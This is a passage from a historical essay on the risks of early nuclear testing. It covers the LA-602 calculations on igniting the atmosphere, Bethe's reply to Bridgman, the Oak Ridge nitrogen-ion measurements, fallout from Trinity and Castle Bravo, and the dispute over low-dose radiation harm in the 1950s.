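A hot region must also be large enough to keep the energy it produces. If it is too small, the alpha particles from the fusion reactions escape into cold air before they have heated the region much. LA-602 estimates that an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres through such hot air before giving up its energy, so the smallest sphere that could sustain a reaction would have about that radius.

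One can recompute the energy this would take:

- The sphere has a volume of 4/3 × π × 57³, or about 780,000 cubic metres.
- At about 5 × 10²⁵ nuclei per cubic metre, counting oxygen as well as nitrogen, it contains 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and nearly 3 × 10³² electrons.
- At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, since the average is one and a half times the temperature. The nuclei together need 6 × 10³² MeV.
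- The cooler electrons bring the total to about 8 × 10³² MeV.

This equals about 30,000 megatons of TNT, or 600 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that a fission bomb would have to split about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium to supply the required energy, assuming that all the energy released went into heating the air. They thought that at most one per cent would, because a fission bomb loses most of its energy as radiation. This raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms. The Trinity bomb split about 1.4 kilograms, or about a hundred-millionth of that amount. In the abstract, they give the size of the required bomb as more than 1,000 cubic metres.

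The arithmetic is easy to check, but the energy depends strongly on the 57-metre radius, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei rearrange themselves into oxygen and carbon, which are more strongly charged than alpha particles and stop sooner. A sphere with a radius of 7 metres would then be enough, and it would need only about 55 megatons, slightly more than the 50-megaton bomb the Soviet Union exploded in 1961.

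Two other facts make this case much less alarming. The reaction that produces oxygen and carbon releases only about 10.5 MeV, so the lowest safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.7. The bomb's energy would also be hard to concentrate in the air. A sphere of air 7 metres in radius weighs less than two tonnes, while a 55-megaton bomb would weigh many times more, and its casing and debris would take up most of the heat.

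LA-602 nevertheless treats hydrogen bombs as potentially more dangerous than fission bombs. Deuterium nuclei carry only one charge and deflect electrons weakly, so burning deuterium radiates less and leaves more of its energy in moving particles. The one per cent figure that made fission bombs look inadequate would therefore not apply to hydrogen bombs.

### Compton scattering and what the argument left open

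A larger bomb does not avoid the problem, because a larger ball of hot air loses energy in another way. In a small ball, the X-rays from the electrons escape. In a larger one, they are likely to hit other electrons on the way out and take energy from them. Bethe had found that Teller's first plans for the Super left out this process, known as the inverse Compton effect.

In air of normal density, an X-ray travels roughly 40 metres between such collisions. The hot region must be at least that large to retain its alpha particles, so it can hardly avoid the extra loss. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that this effect would stop a reaction by the time it had spread a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. They concluded that a chain reaction in air was impossible even with the enormous bombs they had considered.

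This step relies on well-tested physics for each collision but on a simplified picture of the fire as a whole. The authors treated the reaction as a smooth, flat front moving through still air. They admitted that their numbers might be somewhat wrong and that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. They had ignored the expansion of the hot air, which would have cooled it and made a self-sustaining fire less likely, but they could not check every shape the fire might take or every way it might move.

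They also noted that a reaction could be a disaster even if it went out, so proving that it would eventually stop gave less assurance than proving that it could not start. Burning the nitrogen within 300 metres of a bomb would release more than a million megatons, and they warned that the shock and radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide.

LA-602 concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that an unlimited spread is even less likely. It adds that further work is "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations. The calculation had treated the nuclear reaction as being as dangerous as was plausible, and still found that the air would not burn. The call for further work is therefore better read as a concern that the analysis had missed something, which no choice of cross section could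 rule out. Some readers have instead taken it as an admission that the danger was real.

### Teller's letter of October 1945

Teller had been much less guarded ten months earlier. In a letter to Fermi of 31 October 1945, he ruled out ignition by the Super on the grounds that energy would be no more concentrated in it than in an atomic bomb. He wrote that the danger "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

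This is hard to reconcile with the report he signed in 1946. Even if a hydrogen bomb's energy is no more concentrated, LA-602 points out that the bomb can put more of that energy into heating the air. LA-602 also calls for more research on a question that Teller treats as settled in the letter. Teller may have become more careful once he and his colleagues had worked through the problem again. He may also have written differently for different readers, since the report was a technical paper for people who could check it.

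According to both documents, an ordinary explosion would not ignite the air. But one well-informed physicist's expressed confidence changed considerably between them, within a year and with no new measurement of the nitrogen reaction.

### Bridgman's protest before the Bikini tests

The next challenge came from outside nuclear physics. In the summer of 1946 the US Navy planned to explode atomic bombs among a fleet of ships at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. At least one bomb was to explode under water, which nobody had tried before, and water contains far more hydrogen than air does.

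Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who would soon win the Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe to object. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought that even the best mind lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory". He wrote that the argument for running even the slightest risk of so great a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

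Bridgman did not really expect the ocean to burn. He was more afraid that if the public later learned that scientists had dismissed such a danger on flimsy evidence, a backlash might end scientific freedom. He therefore had reason to demand a careful answer even if it was almost certain to be reassuring.

Bridgman's point about imagination is the same one LA-602 concedes in its last lines. But if the limits of imagination are enough to stop a test, no calculation can ever permit one, because a calculation covers only what somebody has thought of. Bridgman offered no way to tell which new territory deserves such caution.

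Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, had the letter forwarded on 13 March to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the bomb project. Its effect, if any, is unclear. The Bikini tests went ahead in July, including the underwater explosion, and LA-602 appeared a few weeks later. Bridgman's protest may have prompted someone to ask for a written analysis, but no known document shows that it did.

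### Bethe's public answer

Two days after Bradbury passed the letter on, Bethe answered the general worry in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the bomb project had started the year before. Bethe (1946) mentions letters from many scientists but does not name Bridgman. Bethe called the concern "very well taken" and said that anyone planning a test had to examine the possible dangers in great detail.

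Bethe estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to only about a million degrees. The parts that do not explode, such as the firing mechanism and the metal that reflects neutrons back into the core, weigh many times more than the uranium or plutonium and absorb heat. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, so physicists can use stars to see how fast nuclei react at temperatures higher than the bomb produces.

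Protons react extremely slowly. They would take several million years to use up the carbon in the sun if other reactions did not replace it. Bethe calculated that this was too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. Two protons can also combine directly to form deuterium, but this would take billions of years, which is too slow by a factor of 10¹⁷. Deuterium nuclei react with each other much more readily, but even pure deuterium would fall far short of sustaining a reaction at 20 million degrees, and seawater has only about one deuterium atom for every 6,000 atoms of ordinary hydrogen.

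Several correspondents had asked why stars burn if water cannot. Bethe explained that a star is so large and opaque that its radiation takes a very long time to escape, so even a feeble reaction can keep it hot. A bomb heats a small volume, which quickly loses its heat to the cold water around it. At 20 million degrees, the most favourable reactions would replace the lost energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly.

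This figure does not conflict with the safety factor of 1.6, though the two differ greatly. Bethe asked what would happen at temperatures a bomb might produce, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for the worst possible temperature, whether or not anything could produce it. Bethe's question was the relevant one for deciding whether to go ahead at Bikini, and his margin was so large that errors of a factor of ten or a thousand made no difference.

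Bethe also replied to the complaint that physicists were extrapolating beyond what they knew. He wrote that the particles in a nuclear explosion have lower energies than those in ordinary laboratory experiments. Physicists should be careful about predicting what happens at higher energies, where new phenomena will appear, but quantum mechanics had proved reliable at lower ones. The greatest danger was an undiscovered resonance. Bethe allowed for the strongest resonance possible and still found the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He again cited the stars as evidence, arguing that if the common elements could burn easily at these temperatures, stars would already have used them up. He acknowledged that this evidence was not fully independent, since astronomers also rely on theory to determine the temperature inside stars.

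This partly answers Bridgman's objection, because a test that stays within familiar energies is less of a step into unknown conditions than its violence suggests. The answer is less convincing for the weapons that came next. Bethe claimed safety for every atomic bomb "developed or conceived on paper", and by then Teller's group had spent years planning the Super. Its burning deuterium would have to be much hotter than the centre of the sun, so the comparison with stars does not cover it. Details of the Super were secret, so readers of the *Bulletin* could not check whether Bethe's claim included it.

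Bethe seems to have seen the difficulty. He expected future bombs to be safe too, but he called it "absolutely essential" to study each improved design in detail before testing it. He concluded that the chance of an error in the theory was immeasurably smaller than the danger of atomic war, and that scientists should direct the public's attention to international control of the bomb.

### The measurements at Oak Ridge

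In January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. That August Alexander Zucker, a physicist who had just finished his doctorate, arrived at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. His superiors asked him for a beam of nitrogen ions, the first step towards measuring the quantity that LA-602 had to assume.

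Zucker had to accelerate nitrogen nuclei to make them collide hard enough to react. An accelerator exerts more force on an atom that has lost several electrons, so he and a colleague, Royce Jones, built a source of nitrogen stripped of three electrons, which worked by November 1950. The next spring he began work on a cyclotron, a machine that drives particles round in a widening spiral. It was 63 inches across and sat between magnets that had once been used to separate uranium. Designing, building and installing it took about nine months.

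Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953), in *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, used the machine to fire nitrogen at energies of up to 30 MeV at various targets. When a moving nitrogen nucleus strikes one at rest, half the energy carries the pair forward, so a 30 MeV beam gives a collision energy of 15 MeV, well above the barrier of about 8.5 MeV. They bombarded each target for one to thirty minutes, removed it through an air lock and put it under a Geiger counter, usually within about two minutes. The radioactivity showed which new nuclei had formed and how many.

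A Geiger counter cannot detect stable products, and the reaction that LA-602 had singled out produces magnesium-24, which is stable. The physicists therefore could not count that reaction directly and had to judge nitrogen's overall reactivity from the reactions they could detect.

Harry Reynolds and Zucker concluded that the cross section was too small to make ignition a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke likewise report that the Oak Ridge group found fusion less probable than the geometric cross section implied. Neither account gives the measured value. Later measurements suggest the true figure probably never exceeds 1 barn, half of what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed. Halving the cross section halves the energy gain, so the lowest safety factor would rise from 1.6 to more than 3.

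Y-12's history of the experiment overstates its importance by presenting it as the pivotal test of whether the hydrogen bomb would destroy the atmosphere. LA-602 had already found that air would not burn with a cross section of 2 barns. The measurement alone could have overturned that result only if it had come out above 3 barns, a value hard to reconcile with theory. The experiment was valuable because it replaced an assumption with an observation in the part of the argument where observation was possible. It could not address the more complex modes of burning that LA-602 had left open.

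Zucker recalled that, for security reasons, nobody told him and the other experimenters directly why the data were wanted. This reduced the risk that they would lean towards the answer their employer hoped for, but it also meant they could not ask whether they were making the right measurement.

Truman committed the country to the hydrogen bomb before Zucker arrived, and work on the weapon continued while Zucker built his cyclotron. The cyclotron is unlikely to have been running before the end of 1951, and the first hydrogen device exploded in November 1952. Reynolds and Zucker may have had their answer by then, but the accounts give no date for it, and nothing in them suggests that anyone would have postponed the test to wait for it.

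Wiescher and Langanke write that fear of ignition persisted throughout the testing programme and that bigger bombs reduced the estimated margin of safety. The Oak Ridge accelerator is good evidence that somebody took the question seriously enough to pay for an answer, but there are few other signs that it troubled the weapon designers, who were struggling to make even deuterium burn. A larger yield also does not change the safety factor at a given temperature, and even the 50-megaton Soviet explosion of 1961 did not ignite the atmosphere. Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, later extended the calculation to the oceans and found ignition impossible there too.

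Neutrons from nuclear explosions did turn some of the nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which is radioactive. Cosmic rays constantly produce carbon-14 too, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled its proportion in the atmosphere, and plants and animals had taken it up. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had considered neutrons hitting nitrogen only as a possible source of heat.

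## 1945 to 1954: fallout from Trinity to Castle Bravo

Physicists foresaw fallout before anyone worried about igniting the air. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, warned the British government that wind would spread a uranium bomb's radioactive products, which could kill large numbers of civilians. Nobody doubted that a bomb would make these products, but how much would come down, and on whom, depended on dust and weather. Los Alamos began to study those questions closely only in the spring of 1945, as the first test approached.

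### What the Trinity planners expected

On 7 May 1945 the laboratory rehearsed the test by blowing up 108 tons of conventional explosives in the New Mexico desert. The staff had run tubing through the stack of explosives and filled it with a dissolved slug of irradiated metal to trace where radioactive material went. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history of the test by a Los Alamos historian, reports that Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98 per cent of the material rose into the sky. Hempelmann later concluded that very little of it was ever likely to reach the ground.

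The physicist Herbert Anderson noticed, however, that pulverised soil had picked up most of the radioactivity. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, suggests that this finding may have influenced two other Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee. Weeks before the test, they warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. They estimated that in the hours after the explosion a person in the area could receive about 22 roentgens (R), the unit then used for exposure to X-rays and gamma rays. The safety standard of the time was 0.1 R a day, and a dose of about 500 R was usually fatal.

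Hirschfelder later recalled that "very few people believed us". Hempelmann and his deputy, James Nolan, thought serious harm less likely but accepted that an evacuation might be necessary. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that even on "the most extreme assumptions" no community would receive a serious dose. By the standards of the time, 22 R might not have counted as serious, but he also wrote that nobody outside the area the project controlled would be measurably exposed, which contradicted Hirschfelder and Magee.

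Nolan took a safety plan to General Groves, who feared that an evacuation would attract the press. By Nolan's account, Groves asked him whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the owner of a sensational newspaper chain. A more senior doctor, Stafford Warren, finally persuaded Groves to approve the plan, partly because Groves wanted to avoid lawsuits. The project's claims officer wanted the monitors to keep signed, handwritten notes that would stand up in court.

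To prepare for a possible evacuation, the army stationed 144 soldiers near the hamlet of Bingham with 140 vehicles and enough shelter and food for 450 people for two days. Pairs of monitors would drive set routes with radiation meters, and Joseph Hoffman, a physicist, had sole authority to order an evacuation. Officials had also written a press release that would blame the evacuation on an explosion at an ammunition dump containing gas shells.

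The plan's weakness was its high threshold for evacuation. Two days before the test, the doctors set an upper limit of 75 R over two weeks and raised the hourly limit to 15 R. The ordinary standard of 0.1 R a day would have allowed 1.4 R over two weeks, so the planners were prepared to leave families in place at more than 50 times that dose. They also considered only radiation from outside the body and ignored what people might breathe in or swallow.

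### The morning of 16 July

Rain fell on the site during the night. If the bomb had exploded in a storm, the rain would have washed concentrated debris onto whoever lived below, so the organisers moved the test from 4:00 to 5:30. Carr fairly argues that they sacrificed secrecy for safety, since more people would be awake to see the flash, but the delay was only an hour and a half. Groves refused to postpone the test to another day because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam.

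The cloud split into three parts, and the highest drifted north-east. At 8:30 Magee measured 20 R an hour about 20 miles from the explosion, in a canyon that the scientists soon renamed Hot Canyon. At 9:05 Hoffman recorded 15 R an hour seven miles east of Bingham, which was exactly the limit. He ordered no evacuation, on the grounds that the high readings came from uninhabited country.

Hoffman was working with poor information. Radios failed, and the headquarters in Albuquerque did not direct the monitors as planned. One monitor, Arthur Breslow, drove through a valley of radioactive dust to find a working radio. He had left his respirator behind and breathed through a slice of bread. A member of Hoffman's team told monitors at Bingham that they were wasting their time. At about 1 p.m., Hoffman sent the soldiers home.

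The next day the doctors found a house about a mile from Hot Canyon. A couple named Ratliff lived there with their young grandson, and the surveys before the test had missed them. It rained the night after the explosion, so the family probably drank some fallout with their water. Mr Ratliff later said the ground and fence posts had looked frosted for several days.

Hempelmann estimated the family's gamma dose at 47 R over two weeks and, in another calculation, at 49.4 R over six weeks. Carr notes that this was well below the 75 R limit, while the National Security Archive notes that it was more than 30 times the normal allowance of 1.4 R. Both comparisons are correct, but the 75 R limit was an emergency figure that three doctors had settled on two days earlier, so it reflected what the planners would tolerate more than what was safe.

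Warren described the danger differently to different readers. In his official report to Groves, which OSTI also quotes, he said that no house the monitors had checked had received a dangerous amount of radiation. But he called the dust a potentially serious hazard over a band 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, and recommended holding future tests where nobody lived within 150 miles. On 22 July he wrote privately to Nolan, "Boy what a narrow escape." He thought many people would have died if the wind had been steady.

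### What the neighbours were told

Local newspapers printed the story that an ammunition dump had exploded. After Hiroshima people knew what had really exploded, but the visiting doctors apparently did not mention any health risk to the Ratliffs. A 2010 report for the Centers for Disease Control, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) quotes, found that nobody warned New Mexico residents beforehand, evacuated them or told them about the hazards afterwards. Monitors had measured exposure rates in public areas 10,000 times higher than the law now allows.

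As many as 600 cattle showed signs of radiation burns, and the army bought 75 of the worst affected. But no one monitored the Mescalero Apache reservation or the town of Ruidoso, where fallout reached a girls' summer camp. Hempelmann admitted years later that a few people had probably received too much radiation. He said "we just assumed we got away with it" because neither those people nor the project could prove the overexposure.

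From 1948 a government-funded team at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed the contaminated land. The team found no significant immediate danger outside the crater area, but it detected plutonium in the soil more than 80 miles away and warned in 1951 of possible long-term hazards. For many years, few people outside the government saw these reports.

### Later dose estimates and compensation

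Seventy-five years after the Trinity test, the National Cancer Institute published the first thorough estimate of the harm. In *Estimated Radiation Doses Received by New Mexico Residents*, Simon, Bouville and colleagues (2020) estimated doses to five organs from 63 radioactive substances, by county, age and ethnic group. They included radioactive material that people ate, drank and inhaled, which the planners in 1945 had left out.

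The institute's companion study of cancer estimated perhaps several hundred extra cases, though the institute cautioned that it could give no firm figure. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra gives the range as 290 to 1,000. Most were thyroid cancers, and most of the victims had lived in five counties. Fallout may account for about 10 per cent of the thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 per cent of all their cancers. Hempelmann was right that nobody could prove it, because New Mexico did not begin recording cancer cases until 30 years after Trinity, and an excess that small would be very hard to find even in good records.

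Some debris travelled much further. In 1945 it contaminated strawboard made in Indiana and Iowa, which spotted the photographic film packed in it. In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026) modelled the winds of July 1945 and found that fallout reached 46 states within ten days. They calculated how much landed but did not estimate doses or illness. A trace in a distant state may have been harmless, but the result undercuts Oppenheimer's belief that the fallout would go unnoticed outside the test site.

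In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act for people who fell ill after atmospheric tests or uranium work, but it left out New Mexicans who had lived downwind of Trinity. The law lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived it on 4 July 2025 and included them. According to the Justice Department's guide for claimants, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, someone who spent a year in New Mexico between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers can receive $100,000. If that person has died, surviving family members can claim.

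On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible people. It had received over 67,000 claims since the revival and approved over 14,000. These figures also cover uranium workers, people who lived near contaminated waste sites and people downwind of the Nevada tests. Claimants do not have to show that radiation caused their cancer, so the number of awards does not show how many people Trinity made ill.

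### How many bombs would poison the world?

In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947), Frederick Reines of Los Alamos estimated how many atomic bombs would make radiation dangerous everywhere. He assumed that each bomb would be like the one dropped on Nagasaki, producing about 4 × 10²⁴ fissions, and that the fission products would spread evenly around the globe. He then calculated the gamma rays that would reach a person on the ground.

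Reines's estimate of how many bombs it would take to kill everyone depended mainly on where he put the debris. He thought it most realistic to place it in a layer of air several kilometres up. Gamma rays travel only about 300 metres through dense air before they are absorbed or scattered, so hardly any would reach the ground. Killing everyone would then take apparently about three bombs for every person alive. Reines also tried spreading the same debris evenly over the earth's surface. In that case about 900,000 bombs would deliver 1,000 R, so roughly 450,000 would deliver the 500 R he took as lethal, at a time when the United States had about a dozen.

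Reines thought his results were accurate only to within a factor of 20, and he expected the debris to collect far more in some places than in others. He also doubted that even very small doses were harmless, because cosmic rays appeared to cause mutations in fruit flies.

But he counted only radiation from outside the body, so his calculation would have missed the danger from fallout in food no matter how many bombs he included.

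The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme in 1947, began Project Gabriel in 1949. Its scientists again asked how much nuclear war the world could stand, this time by tracing fission products through soil, crops and the human body. They judged strontium-90, which collects in bone, to be the greatest long-term hazard. Any estimate now depended on poorly known quantities: how long strontium stayed aloft, how evenly it fell, how readily plants absorbed it and how much of it bone could safely hold.

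Project Sunshine grew out of a meeting in the summer of 1953 at the Rand Corporation, a research institute in California. The chemist Willard Libby and his colleagues proposed measuring strontium-90 in soil, milk and human bone around the world. They particularly wanted the bones of children and stillborn babies, because growing bones take up the most strontium. To keep the purpose secret, they told foreign doctors that they were studying natural radium, and researchers often took the bones without the families' permission. At a closed meeting in January 1955, Libby remarked that anyone who was good at "body snatching" would be serving the country.

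Project Sunshine replaced assumptions about fallout with measurements, as Zucker's cyclotron experiments had done for atmospheric ignition. Zucker, though, could measure nitrogen reactions in a laboratory without setting off a bomb, whereas Libby's team was tracing strontium that earlier tests had already released.

All three studies dealt mainly with worldwide averages after a great many explosions, and none was designed to show what one very large bomb would do to an island 100 miles downwind.

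### Castle Bravo

At 6:45 a.m. on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on the reef at Bikini, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a later report for the US Congress, though other accounts give 5.

The fuel in the Castle Bravo device was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. A neutron striking a lithium-6 nucleus produces helium and tritium, and the tritium readily fuses with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron. The designers assumed that it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

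They had overlooked what very fast neutrons do to it. Above an energy of nearly 3 MeV, a neutron can break lithium-7 apart:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The lithium-7 reaction absorbs about 2.5 MeV, and each fusion of deuterium with tritium releases a neutron of about 14 MeV, far more than the lithium reaction needs. That reaction produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to strike another nucleus. The lithium-7, which had been assumed to be inert, therefore made extra tritium, which fused and released more fast neutrons. Many of those neutrons split uranium in the bomb's casing. Fission supplied about 10 of the 15 megatons, so the error greatly increased the fallout as well as the blast. Ord later cited this error when asking how far people should trust calculations of this kind.

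The fireball touched the reef and drew up vast quantities of coral, which fell as white, radioactive powder. The powder went further east than expected only partly because of a faulty weather forecast, the cause given in the report for Congress. By midnight before the test, the forecasters knew that winds at about 20,000 feet were blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles east of Bikini, and the commanders still decided to go ahead. Rongelap lay well inside the 150 miles that Warren had recommended keeping clear after the far smaller Trinity explosion. The US Navy had moved Rongelap's people to another atoll as a precaution before the much smaller Bikini tests of 1946, but it left them at home before Bravo.

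The powder began to fall on Rongelap a few hours after the explosion, and children played in it. The 64 people there received about 175 R of gamma radiation before American ships evacuated them two days later. Another 18 people from Rongelap, who were on the neighbouring Ailinginae atoll, received about 70 R. Further east, about 150 people on Utirik received about 14 R. On Rongerik, 28 American servicemen running a weather station received about 80 R. The Americans evacuated the servicemen first, the day after the test.

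Many of the Rongelap people vomited in the first two days, and later lost hair and developed skin burns. Radioactive iodine in their food and water raised the doses to their thyroid glands far above the gamma figures, and thyroid tumours began to appear about ten years later. In the 1990s, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues examined 3,709 Marshall Islanders born before Bravo and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). Bravo did not necessarily cause all 30, because some cases would have occurred without the tests and screening also finds small cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

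A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was fishing about 85 miles east of Bikini. White ash fell on its 23 crew for several hours. They did not know what it was, and they lived with it on deck for the two weeks it took to sail home. Later estimates put their doses at roughly 170 to 600 R, and all 23 had radiation sickness when they landed. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The report for Congress attributes his death to infectious hepatitis, probably from blood transfusions, but he needed them because of the fallout.

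That report also says the boat wandered into the restricted zone. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said the same at the time, although most later accounts place it outside. The boat's position helps establish who was to blame, but it is weak evidence of whether the zone was adequate. The Americans made the zone many times larger before the remaining tests in the series.

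In its first public statement, on 11 March, the commission described a "routine atomic test" and some unexpected radioactivity. It said it had moved the islanders and servicemen as a precaution, and added: "There were no burns. All were reported well." The worst burns may not yet have been visible, but many of the islanders had already been ill. By then navy doctors had begun a secret study of the islanders, which provided medical care for them and fallout data for the military.

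The *Lucky Dragon* reached port three days later. After Japanese newspapers reported the crew's illness, the commission could no longer keep the matter quiet. Protests began in Japan and spread. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million without admitting liability. The next month the commission disclosed that fallout had endangered life over about 7,000 square miles, an area nearly the size of Wales.

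### The effort spent on each danger

Fallout received far more labour and money than ignition did. A few theorists examined ignition on paper, and Oak Ridge later built an accelerator to check one of their assumptions. Planning for Trinity's fallout took a rehearsal explosion, teams of monitors and 144 soldiers. Project Sunshine later collected samples around the world.

Ignition, however, got attention earlier than fallout. Carr reproduces a list of questions that Oppenheimer scribbled on the back of a letter in March 1943, as Los Alamos was being set up. In one, Oppenheimer asked about the chances of starting thermonuclear reactions, and "What would this do?" The list mentions radiation only among the bomb's military requirements and includes no question about where the fission products would land.

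There is no sign that studying ignition took resources from precautions against fallout. Konopinski's calculations required no monitors or trucks, and freeing theorists from that work would not have helped find the Ratliffs' house. Secrecy and the timetable did far more to limit the fallout precautions. Ignition was also easier to address without conflicting with the project's aims. Theorists could settle the question to their own satisfaction by calculation, whereas moving families out in advance would have alerted the public, and waiting for better weather would have delayed the bomb.

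The two cases differed most in how people handled uncertainty. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed the worst plausible value for the nitrogen reaction, which had not been measured. Bravo's designers relied on a best estimate, in which lithium-7 added almost nothing to the explosion. They needed a best estimate to design the bomb, but the people drawing the danger zone could have asked how large the explosion would be if the lithium-7 also reacted, and cleared the islands accordingly.

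## 1954 to 1962: the dispute over how much harm fallout did

After Castle Bravo, doctors could see what heavy fallout had done to the people of Rongelap. Nearly everyone else in the world received doses more than a thousand times smaller, with no visible effect. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission said that radiation from the tests was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". In June 1954 Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), replied that almost certainly no level of radiation was harmless to genes. Caron (2003), in *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, notes that Sturtevant was not trying to stop the tests. He thought the gains might justify the risk, but he wanted the government to admit that the risk existed.

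### Measured exposure and calculated deaths

Project Sunshine's scientists could measure strontium-90 directly, but working out people's doses was harder. Edward Lewis, a younger colleague of Sturtevant's, complained in 1955 that the best published fallout figures left out the periods during tests, and that the government had mostly collected fallout on gummed strips instead of using radiation meters.

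Scientists could only infer deaths from fallout. A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other and may appear many years later, so no doctor could trace one to fallout. As with the cancers from Trinity, a small excess would also be hidden among the many other cases in the records. Anyone estimating the worldwide death toll had to make an assumption about the effect of very small doses, because almost all the evidence came from large ones.

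The assumption that most geneticists favoured is now known as the linear no-threshold model. It holds that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, and that no dose is too small to matter. If N people receive an average dose D, and r is the risk per unit of dose, then

extra cases = N × D × r

Experiments supported the model. In 1927 the American geneticist Hermann Muller found that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose, and others later confirmed this for doses down to 25 roentgens (R). If a single hit of radiation can alter a gene, and an altered gene in a body cell can start a cancer, then even the smallest dose carries some risk. In the 1950s there was good evidence for the first condition, but the second was still a hypothesis.

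The commission's doctors expected a threshold, a dose below which radiation does no harm. Many poisons work this way. The body can clear a little alcohol, and a month's supply of sleeping pills taken at once may kill someone who could safely take one a night.

### A worked estimate

*The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, by the physicist von Hippel (2022), provides the figures for an example. They are better than any available in the 1950s and cover all atmospheric tests up to 1980. Doses are in sieverts, and one sievert of this kind of radiation equals roughly 100 R.

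- UNSCEAR, the United Nations radiation committee, estimated that fission products gave the world's population a combined dose of 4 million sieverts. Shared among the 3.2 billion people alive in 1963, this is an average of 0.00125 sieverts each.
- The US National Academies estimated in 2006 that a dose of one sievert, received slowly, gives a person a 5 to 20 per cent chance of developing cancer as a result. At 0.00125 sieverts, the chance is between 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 4,000.
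- Multiplied by 3.2 billion people, this comes to between 200,000 and 800,000 cancers.
- About half of such cancers are fatal, which gives 100,000 to 400,000 deaths.

No individual would have much reason to worry about a risk of 1 in 4,000, yet the total is as large as the population of a city. The extra cases would also be almost impossible to detect. If one person in five would have developed cancer anyway, the same population would have 640 million cases without fallout, and fallout would add at most slightly more than 0.1 per cent.

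Even if radiation did no harm until a person had accumulated 0.1 sieverts, fallout could still cause deaths. The average dose from fallout was 80 times smaller than that, but people received it on top of other radiation. By the age of 30, an American in the 1950s had already received about 0.07 sieverts from natural sources and X-rays. Many people would pass 0.1 sieverts in middle age even without any tests, and after that any fallout would harm them.

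George Beadle, the head of biology at Caltech, pointed out in 1957 that fallout could therefore be harmless only if the threshold lay above the total dose from all sources. This might be more likely if the threshold depended on the rate of exposure, because the body would have time to repair damage that built up slowly. According to a 2022 review, *Advances in the Current Understanding of How Low-Dose Radiation Affects the Cell*, the linear model is still the usual tool for estimating cancer risk, but it is still disputed at low doses.

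### The National Academy's report of 1956

After the Bravo accident, the National Academy of Sciences brought together about 100 American scientists to study radiation. In a draft announcement of their findings, the National Academy of Sciences (1956) warned that any radiation reaching the reproductive cells, "no matter how little", could cause mutations, and that these were almost always harmful. It also said that weapons tests had not raised radiation to dangerous levels, and would not if they continued at the same rate.

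These two statements are compatible only if "dangerous" means something other than "harmful". The Academy's geneticists recommended that people receive, on average, no more than 10 R from man-made sources by age 30. They thought 10 R would do some harm, but no more than society could tolerate. They expected fallout to contribute about 0.1 R over 30 years, compared with 3 R from medical X-rays and 4.3 R from natural sources.

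The Atomic Energy Commission (1956), in an analysis for President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, described the Academy's report as "totally reassuring" about the tests. This fairly described the Academy's conclusion about the rate of testing at the time, but its scientists had also warned that strontium-90 could become a threat if contamination increased substantially. Between 1958 and 1962, countries exploded several times as many megatons as in all the years before.

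Historians still argue over the geneticists' part in the report. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, cite letters from four panel members as evidence that someone else wrote the public version. *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri* (2026), an article about a student of Muller's who had also found no safe dose, objects that Calabrese has spent years attacking scientists who are dead. Who wrote the public version matters to the panel's reputation but is irrelevant to how radiation affects genes.

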